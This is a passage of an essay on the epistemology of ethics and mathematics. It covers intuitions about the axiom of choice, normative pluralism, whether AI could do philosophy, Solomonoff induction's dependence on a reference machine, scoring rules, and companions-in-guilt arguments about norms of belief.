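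Their main example is the *axiom of choice*, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a rule that picks one member from each. It implies that, given any two sets, either they are the same size or one is larger, which seems obviously right. It also implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some mathematicians keep the axiom and revise their intuitions about space, while others would rather weaken it.

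Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that scientists' observations are widely shared, unlike mathematicians' intuitions. Astronomers who believe in dark matter and those who would rather change the laws of motion agree about what the telescopes show, whereas specialists in the foundations of mathematics disagree even about the intuitions that serve as their data. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a successor, and the set theorist Ronald Jensen attributed disputes about axioms to "deeply rooted differences in mathematical taste". These examples show that such disputes exist but not how common they are, and few people share Zeilberger's doubts about counting. They do, however, undermine the idea that everyone starts from the same obvious truths.

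The reliability of mathematical intuitions is also hard to explain. Ancestors who saw one lion to the left and another to the right needed to know that there were two lions, but Ash and Clarke-Doane note that this is a truth of logic about lions and doesn't refer to numbers. Street's evolutionary worry about moral intuitions therefore has a mathematical counterpart.

Mathematics works smoothly anyway because most mathematicians never ask whether the axioms are true. They agree on rules ultimately based on something like ZFC, much as chess players agree on how a bishop moves. Philosophers could imitate this by adopting some principles and ignoring arguments against them. Ash and Clarke-Doane consider this approach to theories of possibility and necessity, and reply that it would only look like progress, because the philosophers wanted to know which principles were true. Likewise in ethics,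 a committee that adopted the head count could prove many theorems about Room 306 without giving the patient any reason to accept its conclusions.

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman found indirect support for mathematics in its use in physics, and this support doesn't depend on intuition. In Solomonoff's terms, a world model that can add is shorter than one that lists every result separately, whereas including a theory of value doesn't shorten the model.

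This difference is real, but it applies to only part of mathematics. Quine, who also thought that mathematics was justified by helping to organise experience, dismissed the infinities that science doesn't need as "mathematical recreation". ZFC implies that some of these exist. Experts agree about what follows from ZFC here just as they do in arithmetic, so support from physics can't explain their agreement. And some philosophers, such as Hartry Field, hold that physics could do without numbers altogether.

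### Two kinds of set and one patient

Ash and Clarke-Doane suggest that disputes about axioms may have no single right answer. On a flat plane, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line that doesn't pass through it, while in hyperbolic geometry many are. Both claims are true, each of its own kind of line, so nobody doing pure geometry asks which is right. Similarly, there may be sets that obey the axiom of choice and set-like things that don't, all existing independently of what anyone thinks. People with opposite intuitions about the axiom would then be correctly describing different things, and they would only have to decide which concept to use for a given purpose. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, makes an exception for arithmetic, holding that there is one correct set of whole numbers.

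Extending this idea to ethics doesn't end the dispute. Suppose there are two properties, what one ought to do by the head count and what one ought to do by the ban. The doctor ought to cut up the patient in the first sense and ought not to in the second, and both statements are true. But the doctor still has to either operate or refrain. Asking which sense of "ought" one ought to use doesn't help, because under each sense, one ought to use that same sense.

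Clarke-Doane has since applied this argument to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose book *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the view that there are normative truths independent of anyone's mind and that we know many of them. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane grants both claims but argues that they don't settle what to do. Even if we know that we ought to kill one person to save five, there is another property, "ought-twin", such that we ought-twin not to, and we still have to decide which to follow.

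A defender of Williamson might say that "ought" picks out the more natural property, the one that marks a deeper division in reality. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word turns out to track a chemical element, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste.

A better reply is that knowing what one ought to do, all things considered, settles what to do, so anyone who still hesitates lacks only willpower. Clarke-Doane asks whether "settles" describes a fact or expresses a commitment. If it describes a fact, there is also a fact about what "settles-twin" the question. If it expresses a commitment, something other than knowledge has ended the deliberation. This seems right about someone who takes the twin property seriously as a guide, though it is hard to imagine being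 such a person. *The Normative Pluriverse* criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the challenge but offers an improved version of it against an important form of realism.

If Clarke-Doane is right, closing the normativity gap would not be enough. Even if a predictor somehow identified the true theory of value, it would only have added a fact to its world model, and its user would still have to decide whether to act on that fact.

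### Philosophy as one more science

Williamson is also the leading defender of the view that philosophy is a science like others. As Ash and Clarke-Doane quote him, the task in studying possibility is "in a scientific spirit to build and test theories". On this view, philosophers judge a general theory as other scientists do, by how well it accounts for what we know. According to a 2026 post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he holds that philosophy can be a science without being a natural science, as mathematics is. He also holds that it is no more about words than ornithology is about the word "bird", and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. He usually argues that a supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences is trivial or misdescribes one of them. The post infers that, if he is right, AI systems that can do the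 other sciences can do philosophy too, though its author thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right that philosophy is different.

Dai replied by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, it still lacks a formalism of its own, and why our understanding of its nature lags so far behind. One commenter suggested that physicists and mathematicians can fix their definitions and move on, whereas philosophers also have to use concepts to study how people form concepts. The post's author answered that every science uses concepts that might be misleading. Another commenter said that contradictions are harder to notice in philosophy than in mathematics, and that philosophers get no corrective feedback from reality.

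Mathematics seems to support each side in part. Set theory formalises what follows from the axioms, and logical induction formalises reasonable guesses about what follows, but neither formalises the choice of axioms. People who argue about the axiom of choice are in much the same position as people who argue about the Repugnant Conclusion, which supports Williamson. Philosophers can also use mathematicians' formalisms, as Arrhenius and Thomas did. But Dai has support too, because most mathematicians can leave the choice of axioms to specialists, while in ethics the choice of principles is usually what is in dispute.

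In a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy is mostly *a priori*, done by thinking rather than by experiment, so machines that think quickly could make fast progress (Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*). But its answers are generally unverifiable, so it is less clear how a machine would come to know them. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

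One reason for this optimism is that people already know things they can't check, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished. Solomonoff induction can explain this example, because a world model with the leprechaun needs a long list of exceptions to its own laws, which makes it much longer in any ordinary programming language. The ban and the head count don't differ in length by anything like that much.

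Bentham's Bulldog also admits that careful reasoning might only make a machine's beliefs consistent and leave its wrong starting points in place, and considers a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman the most promising remedy. Developers would train many systems with different habits of reasoning, such as how much weight they give to intuitions or how they trade simplicity against fit. They would then see which system did best on checkable questions in mathematics, physics and forecasting, and trust its answers to questions that can't be checked.

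This would be a good way to find out which habits of reasoning lead to truth where truth can be checked, and it might expose some bad philosophical arguments. But suppose two of the systems reason identically, and one starts from the judgement that the doctor must not touch the patient in Room 306 while the other starts from the judgement that the doctor must save the five. They will prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, so they will get the same score. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that in morality, good reasoning may not lead to the right view without the right starting intuitions.

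## The value judgements inside theories of prediction

Shulman proposes choosing among reasoning systems by how well they forecast. This requires a value judgement even before the winning system is applied to ethics, because someone has to decide how to score the forecasts, and that depends on a view about what one ought to believe. If a theory of prediction contains such a view, the view needs support, and observation may support it no better than it supports ethical views.

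### Ten safe doses

Suppose ten patients have taken a new drug without harm, and a doctor must decide whether to give it to an eleventh. If 0 stands for a safe dose and 1 for a harmful one, the record is ten 0s. Two hypotheses fit this record, and their lengths (invented for the example) depend on the reference machine.

| Hypothesis | Length on machine A | Length on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose is safe | 3 bits | 9 bits |
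| The first ten doses are safe and all later ones harmful | 9 bits | 3 bits |

Two doctors have the same record, and both follow Bayes' rule. Leaving other hypotheses aside, the doctor who uses machine A gives odds of 64 to 1 that the next dose is safe, while the doctor who uses machine B gives odds of 64 to 1 that it is harmful. The theory permits machine B, though it seems perverse, because any machine that can run every program will do. Rejecting machine B therefore requires a judgement about how one ought to reason.

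Evidence can correct a bad choice of machine, but it could not correct a bad choice between the two theories of welfare. If every dose is safe, the first hypothesis has no log loss, so the doctor with machine B has a total log loss of at most that hypothesis's length, 9 bits. Giving the true outcome a probability of one half or less adds at least 1 bit of loss, so this doctor can make that mistake at most nine times. On a machine that needs a million bits to express "every dose is safe", the limit is a million times. The theorem behind these limits covers both machines, but it doesn't determine how many mistakes are too many.

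The theorem that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities assumes that some program in the pool generates the digits, and it doesn't determine which of the infinitely many mixtures to use. It also doesn't help the doctor, who has to decide about the eleventh patient before the forecasts have converged.

Solomonoff's preference for short programs is a further choice, because it depends on the coin being fair. If the coin landed on 1 nine times in ten, a program of eight 1s would have more weight (0.43) than a shorter program of three 0s (0.001). Sterkenburg describes a theorem showing that, across all suitable machines, an unfair coin like this one yields exactly the same set of predictors as a fair one. The same predictor can therefore be described as favouring short programs or as favouring programs full of 1s, and it is equally reliable under both descriptions.

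### Universal or computable, but not both

The pool contains only patterns that some program can generate. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature is not, to his knowledge, subject to the same restrictions as statisticians. One could defend the restriction by assuming that nature is computable, but no record of observations could refute that assumption, because any finite string of digits has a program that prints it.

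Another defence starts from the methods statisticians can use. They can use only methods that a computer could carry out, so perhaps a predictor should count as universal if it does well whenever any such method does. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. This is an argument about what it makes sense to do when one doesn't know what the world is like, so it already relies on a norm.

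A mixture of all computable predictors comes close to meeting this standard, but people can't use it because it isn't computable. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. He proved that every computable predictor misses some computable pattern.

Solomonoff's theory, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it, widens the pool to avoid this problem. The pool includes any assignment of probabilities that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value and never overshoot. The mixture then belongs to its own pool. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and a computer can't approximate the ratio from below. Its estimates eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they are close, so anyone who needs a forecast has to decide when to stop calculating.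 They can't carry out an uncomputable stopping rule, and a computable one gives them an ordinary computable predictor, which some computable pattern will defeat.

Solomonoff proposed treating the theory as a "gold standard" that real methods approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor can count as an approximation, given a suitable choice of machine and time limit. This includes a predictor that always gives each digit a probability of 50 per cent. Even after a million 0s, that predictor would disagree with an approximation that had learned the pattern, and further 0s would not change this. Sterkenburg cites a 2023 argument that this leaves defenders of the theory with a dilemma. They answer worries about the choice of machine by pointing out that the ideal predictors converge, and worries about computability by recommending approximations, but approximations need not converge.

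Every method that people can use therefore favours some patterns over others. Sterkenburg advises thinking hard about which biases a learning method should have. This is sensible, but no theorem about universal prediction will determine which biases those are.

### How to score a forecaster

Suppose two forecasters give the chance of rain on each of five days, and it rains every day. The cautious one says 50 per cent each time. The bold one says 90 per cent on four days and 1 per cent on the other. We can score them by log loss, as Solomonoff induction does, or by the *Brier score*, which here is the sum of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Lower is better on both.

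| Forecaster | Log loss (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| Bold | 7.25 | 1.02 |

Log loss punishes one confident mistake more heavily, relative to a lot of hesitation, than the Brier score does, so it favours cautious forecasters and the Brier score favours bold ones. Weather data can't show which rule is right, however much of it we collect.

We can reject some rules on other grounds. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and the penalty is the unsquared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Saying 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.42, while saying 100 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. On the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the forecaster does best by being honest. Rules that always reward honesty are called *strictly proper*. Anyone who wants forecasters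 to report what they think has reason to use such a rule, but log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so this reason doesn't help us choose between them.

The philosopher James Joyce used scores of this kind to defend the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives a probability of 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain. The traditional criticism is that this person can be talked into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose. They would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, and would lose 20 pence whatever the weather. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce considers this criticism too practical to show what is wrong with the beliefs themselves. He argues that beliefs that break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could be. On the Brier score,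 this person's penalty is 0.52 (0.4² + 0.6²) whether or not it rains, while giving 50 per cent to each would bring a penalty of 0.50 either way.

This arithmetic alone doesn't show that one ought to obey the laws of probability. That claim is a norm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* explains, because it concerns how degrees of belief ought to be, not how they are. Deriving it requires a premise about what makes beliefs good. Richard Pettigrew, who has developed Joyce's approach, uses *veritism*, the view that accuracy is the only thing that fundamentally matters in a belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, other philosophers also value wisdom, understanding or the love of truth for their own sake. Someone who has memorised a thousand train times may have more accurate beliefs about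 the railway than someone who understands why its trains run late. Veritists and their opponents can agree on all the facts about both people and still disagree about what is valuable. But nearly everyone in this debate counts accuracy as important, so their disagreement is narrower than the one between the ban and the head count.

### Cuneo's companions

If theories of prediction rest on norms of belief, Harman's complaint about moral facts may apply to these norms too. Terence Cuneo's 2007 book *The Normative Web* uses this comparison to defend moral realism. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people are suspicious of moral facts partly because these facts apply to people regardless of what they want, fit badly into a scientific picture of the world, and do little to explain other facts. Cuneo argues that facts about what one ought to believe share these features.

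1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what one ought to believe.
2. There are facts about what one ought to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo defends step 2 by arguing that denying it is self-defeating. If there are no facts about what one ought to believe, nobody has any reason to believe anything, including that there are no such facts.

Sharon Street's evolutionary argument supports the comparison. Ancestors who expected the future to resemble the past tended to survive, and Street asks what it adds to say that they had also grasped a fact about what they had reason to believe. The same point applies to the doctors. If the eleventh dose is safe, machine A has predicted better than machine B. Whether one ought to trust A for that reason is a separate question, and the results of the doses are equally probable whichever answer is correct.

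Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, grants that neither moral facts nor facts about norms of belief help to explain our beliefs, but rejects Cuneo's conclusion. The case against moral facts relies on Ockham's razor, the principle that we should deny the existence of things our explanations don't need. One can coherently use the razor against moral facts, but not to argue that there are no norms of belief, because the razor is itself such a norm. Wittwer concludes that the lack of an explanatory role threatens only moral facts.

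Wittwer's argument is a good reply to Cuneo, but it also confirms that reasoning from evidence begins with at least one norm. It shows that nobody can coherently use the razor against norms of belief, but not that observation supports those norms. Two people who disagree about how much simplicity should count both have to accept some norm, and the argument doesn't help them choose which one.

### Norms of belief as advice

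A more popular reply to Cuneo is that norms of belief are only advice about reaching a goal. Cuneo's reviewer imagines a book of facts about which methods catch the most fish. Intelligent cows admire its accuracy but have no use for it, while intelligent seals treat the same facts as guidance. Facts about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs may likewise be ordinary facts that guide us only because we all want to get things right.

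Cuneo objects that such norms would lapse for anyone with a different goal. A man who wants always to believe the worst of you, but sees you rescue children from a fire, would still be justified in believing that you are brave. *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, Cuneo and Case's review of a book by the philosopher Christopher Cowie, adds the example of the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whose machines satisfy all their desires. Cuneo and Case think that such people would still have reason to avoid superstition, even if it did them no harm. They acknowledge that Cowie might not share this intuition. It is hard to see how they could persuade him, since an intuition about what people ought to believe is as hard to check as one about what they ought to do.

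Cowie avoids goals altogether. In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), he gives the example of a departure board that lists a train at 08:25. The board makes it more probable that the train leaves at 08:25, whatever anyone wants. This is an ordinary fact about probability, so someone who denies that there are any norms can accept it. Chris Heathwood similarly argues, in *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments* (2009), that we can plausibly identify facts about reasonable belief with descriptive facts, but not moral facts. Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, replies that separating evidence from reasons leads to absurdity. Saying "I have evidence that the train leaves at 08:25 but no reason to believe it" seems as odd as saying "It's raining but I don't believe it."

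The example of the two doctors poses a different problem for Cowie. Evidence changes a probability only relative to some prior. Given ten safe doses, a safe eleventh dose is very probable on machine A's prior and very improbable on machine B's. Both of these are ordinary facts, but they don't determine which prior the doctor should use for the eleventh patient. The goal of accuracy doesn't determine it either, because both doctors want to be right.

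Reasoning like machine A's has worked for centuries, but that record is evidence about the next dose only if we assume that what has worked will go on working. So the record alone can't show that the doctors' disagreement is a purely factual one about the means to their shared goal. If we object to someone who always expects patterns to break that this has failed every time, they will answer that they expect the pattern of failure to break too. Their rule supports itself just as ours does, and the record counts against them only if we interpret it using our rule.

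This puts induction in the same logical position as a moral principle that people can defend only by appealing to the principle itself. But someone who expects patterns to break has to admit, day after day, that yesterday's prediction was wrong, even if they learn nothing from it. Supporters of the ban and the head count never have to admit such an error.

### A mind that can't doubt its prior

Wei Dai argues in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent with a fixed universal prior can't discover that the prior is wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule. The agent's hypotheses are programs that predict digits. "I ought to have used different weights" doesn't predict any digits, so it isn't among them. Its probability is zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero. If the digits followed a rule that no program can compute, the agent would keep looking for a program that fits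 them and would never consider that it was wrong to restrict itself to programs.

People seem able to question a prior. They invented the universal prior and then came to doubt it, which puzzles Dai, since evolution could hardly have prepared our ancestors for such work. Dai suggests three possible explanations. Perhaps nearly all minds can do philosophy and agents with fixed priors are unusual. Perhaps the ability is a side effect of something else that evolution selected for. Or perhaps people were just lucky. Dai doesn't know how to tell which is right.

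To Dai, an agent that can't see the flaw in its prior seems defective, and the flaw isn't a matter of opinion just because the agent can't see it. Dai is less confident about ethics, because morality may be only a complicated process particular to human minds. This contrast between rationality and ethics is convincing for the laws of probability. However its brain works, a creature that gives 60 per cent to rain and 60 per cent to no rain could have been more accurate whatever the weather. The contrast is less convincing for the choice of prior. People find "every dose is safe" simpler than "the first ten doses are safe and all later ones harmful", but a creature with a different language might not. The laws of probability are then like the requirement that moral principles be consistent, which supporters of the ban and the head count both accept. Choosing a prior is like choosing between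 those two theories.

### How far would people converge?

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether there are normative facts with a question of degree. He asks how far people's normative beliefs would converge as they acquired better concepts for understanding the world, such as oxidation, which replaced phlogiston in explanations of fire. Ngo calls the converging end of the scale realism and the diverging end anti-realism.

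In his examples, a new understanding of the self can make people's values more alike or less alike. An egoist who cares only about their own pleasure might accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. They would then have reason to care somewhat about people who are partly them, which would move them closer to a utilitarian. Two people who both refuse to coerce others might come to think of a mind as a collection of competing parts. If one then decided that using guilt to force oneself to act is also coercion, and the other didn't, they would no longer agree.

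Ngo expects more convergence about rationality than about morality, because results in probability theory and decision theory increasingly limit what counts as rational. If someone refuses to change how they reason, we can show them what they will lose. If two people care only about wealth but discount the future at rates one percentage point apart, one can be 20,000 times richer after a thousand years. Ngo is also impressed by *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if deciding for everyone who runs the same decision procedure. Selfish agents who reason this way can act more like altruists. But Ngo doubts that there is a complete account of rationality to converge on.

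The argument from losses works only on people who mind the loss. Someone who cares about money has reason to avoid a Dutch book, but a supporter of the ban already knows that following it sometimes leads to deaths, so pointing this out gives them no new reason to change their mind.

Observation bears on Ngo's question, because historians can study how values changed when concepts did, and a good predictor could forecast further changes. But people can adapt old values to new concepts in silly ways, such as by pretending nothing has changed, so Ngo counts only reasonable adaptations. He suggests defining "reasonable" by whatever standard of rationality people would converge on, and accepts that if their standards diverge, any adaptation is allowed. Even if they converge, we still have to assume that their shared standard is a good one. If all the doctors in a hospital used machine B, they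 would agree to withhold the eleventh dose, but their agreement would not be evidence that the drug was harmful.
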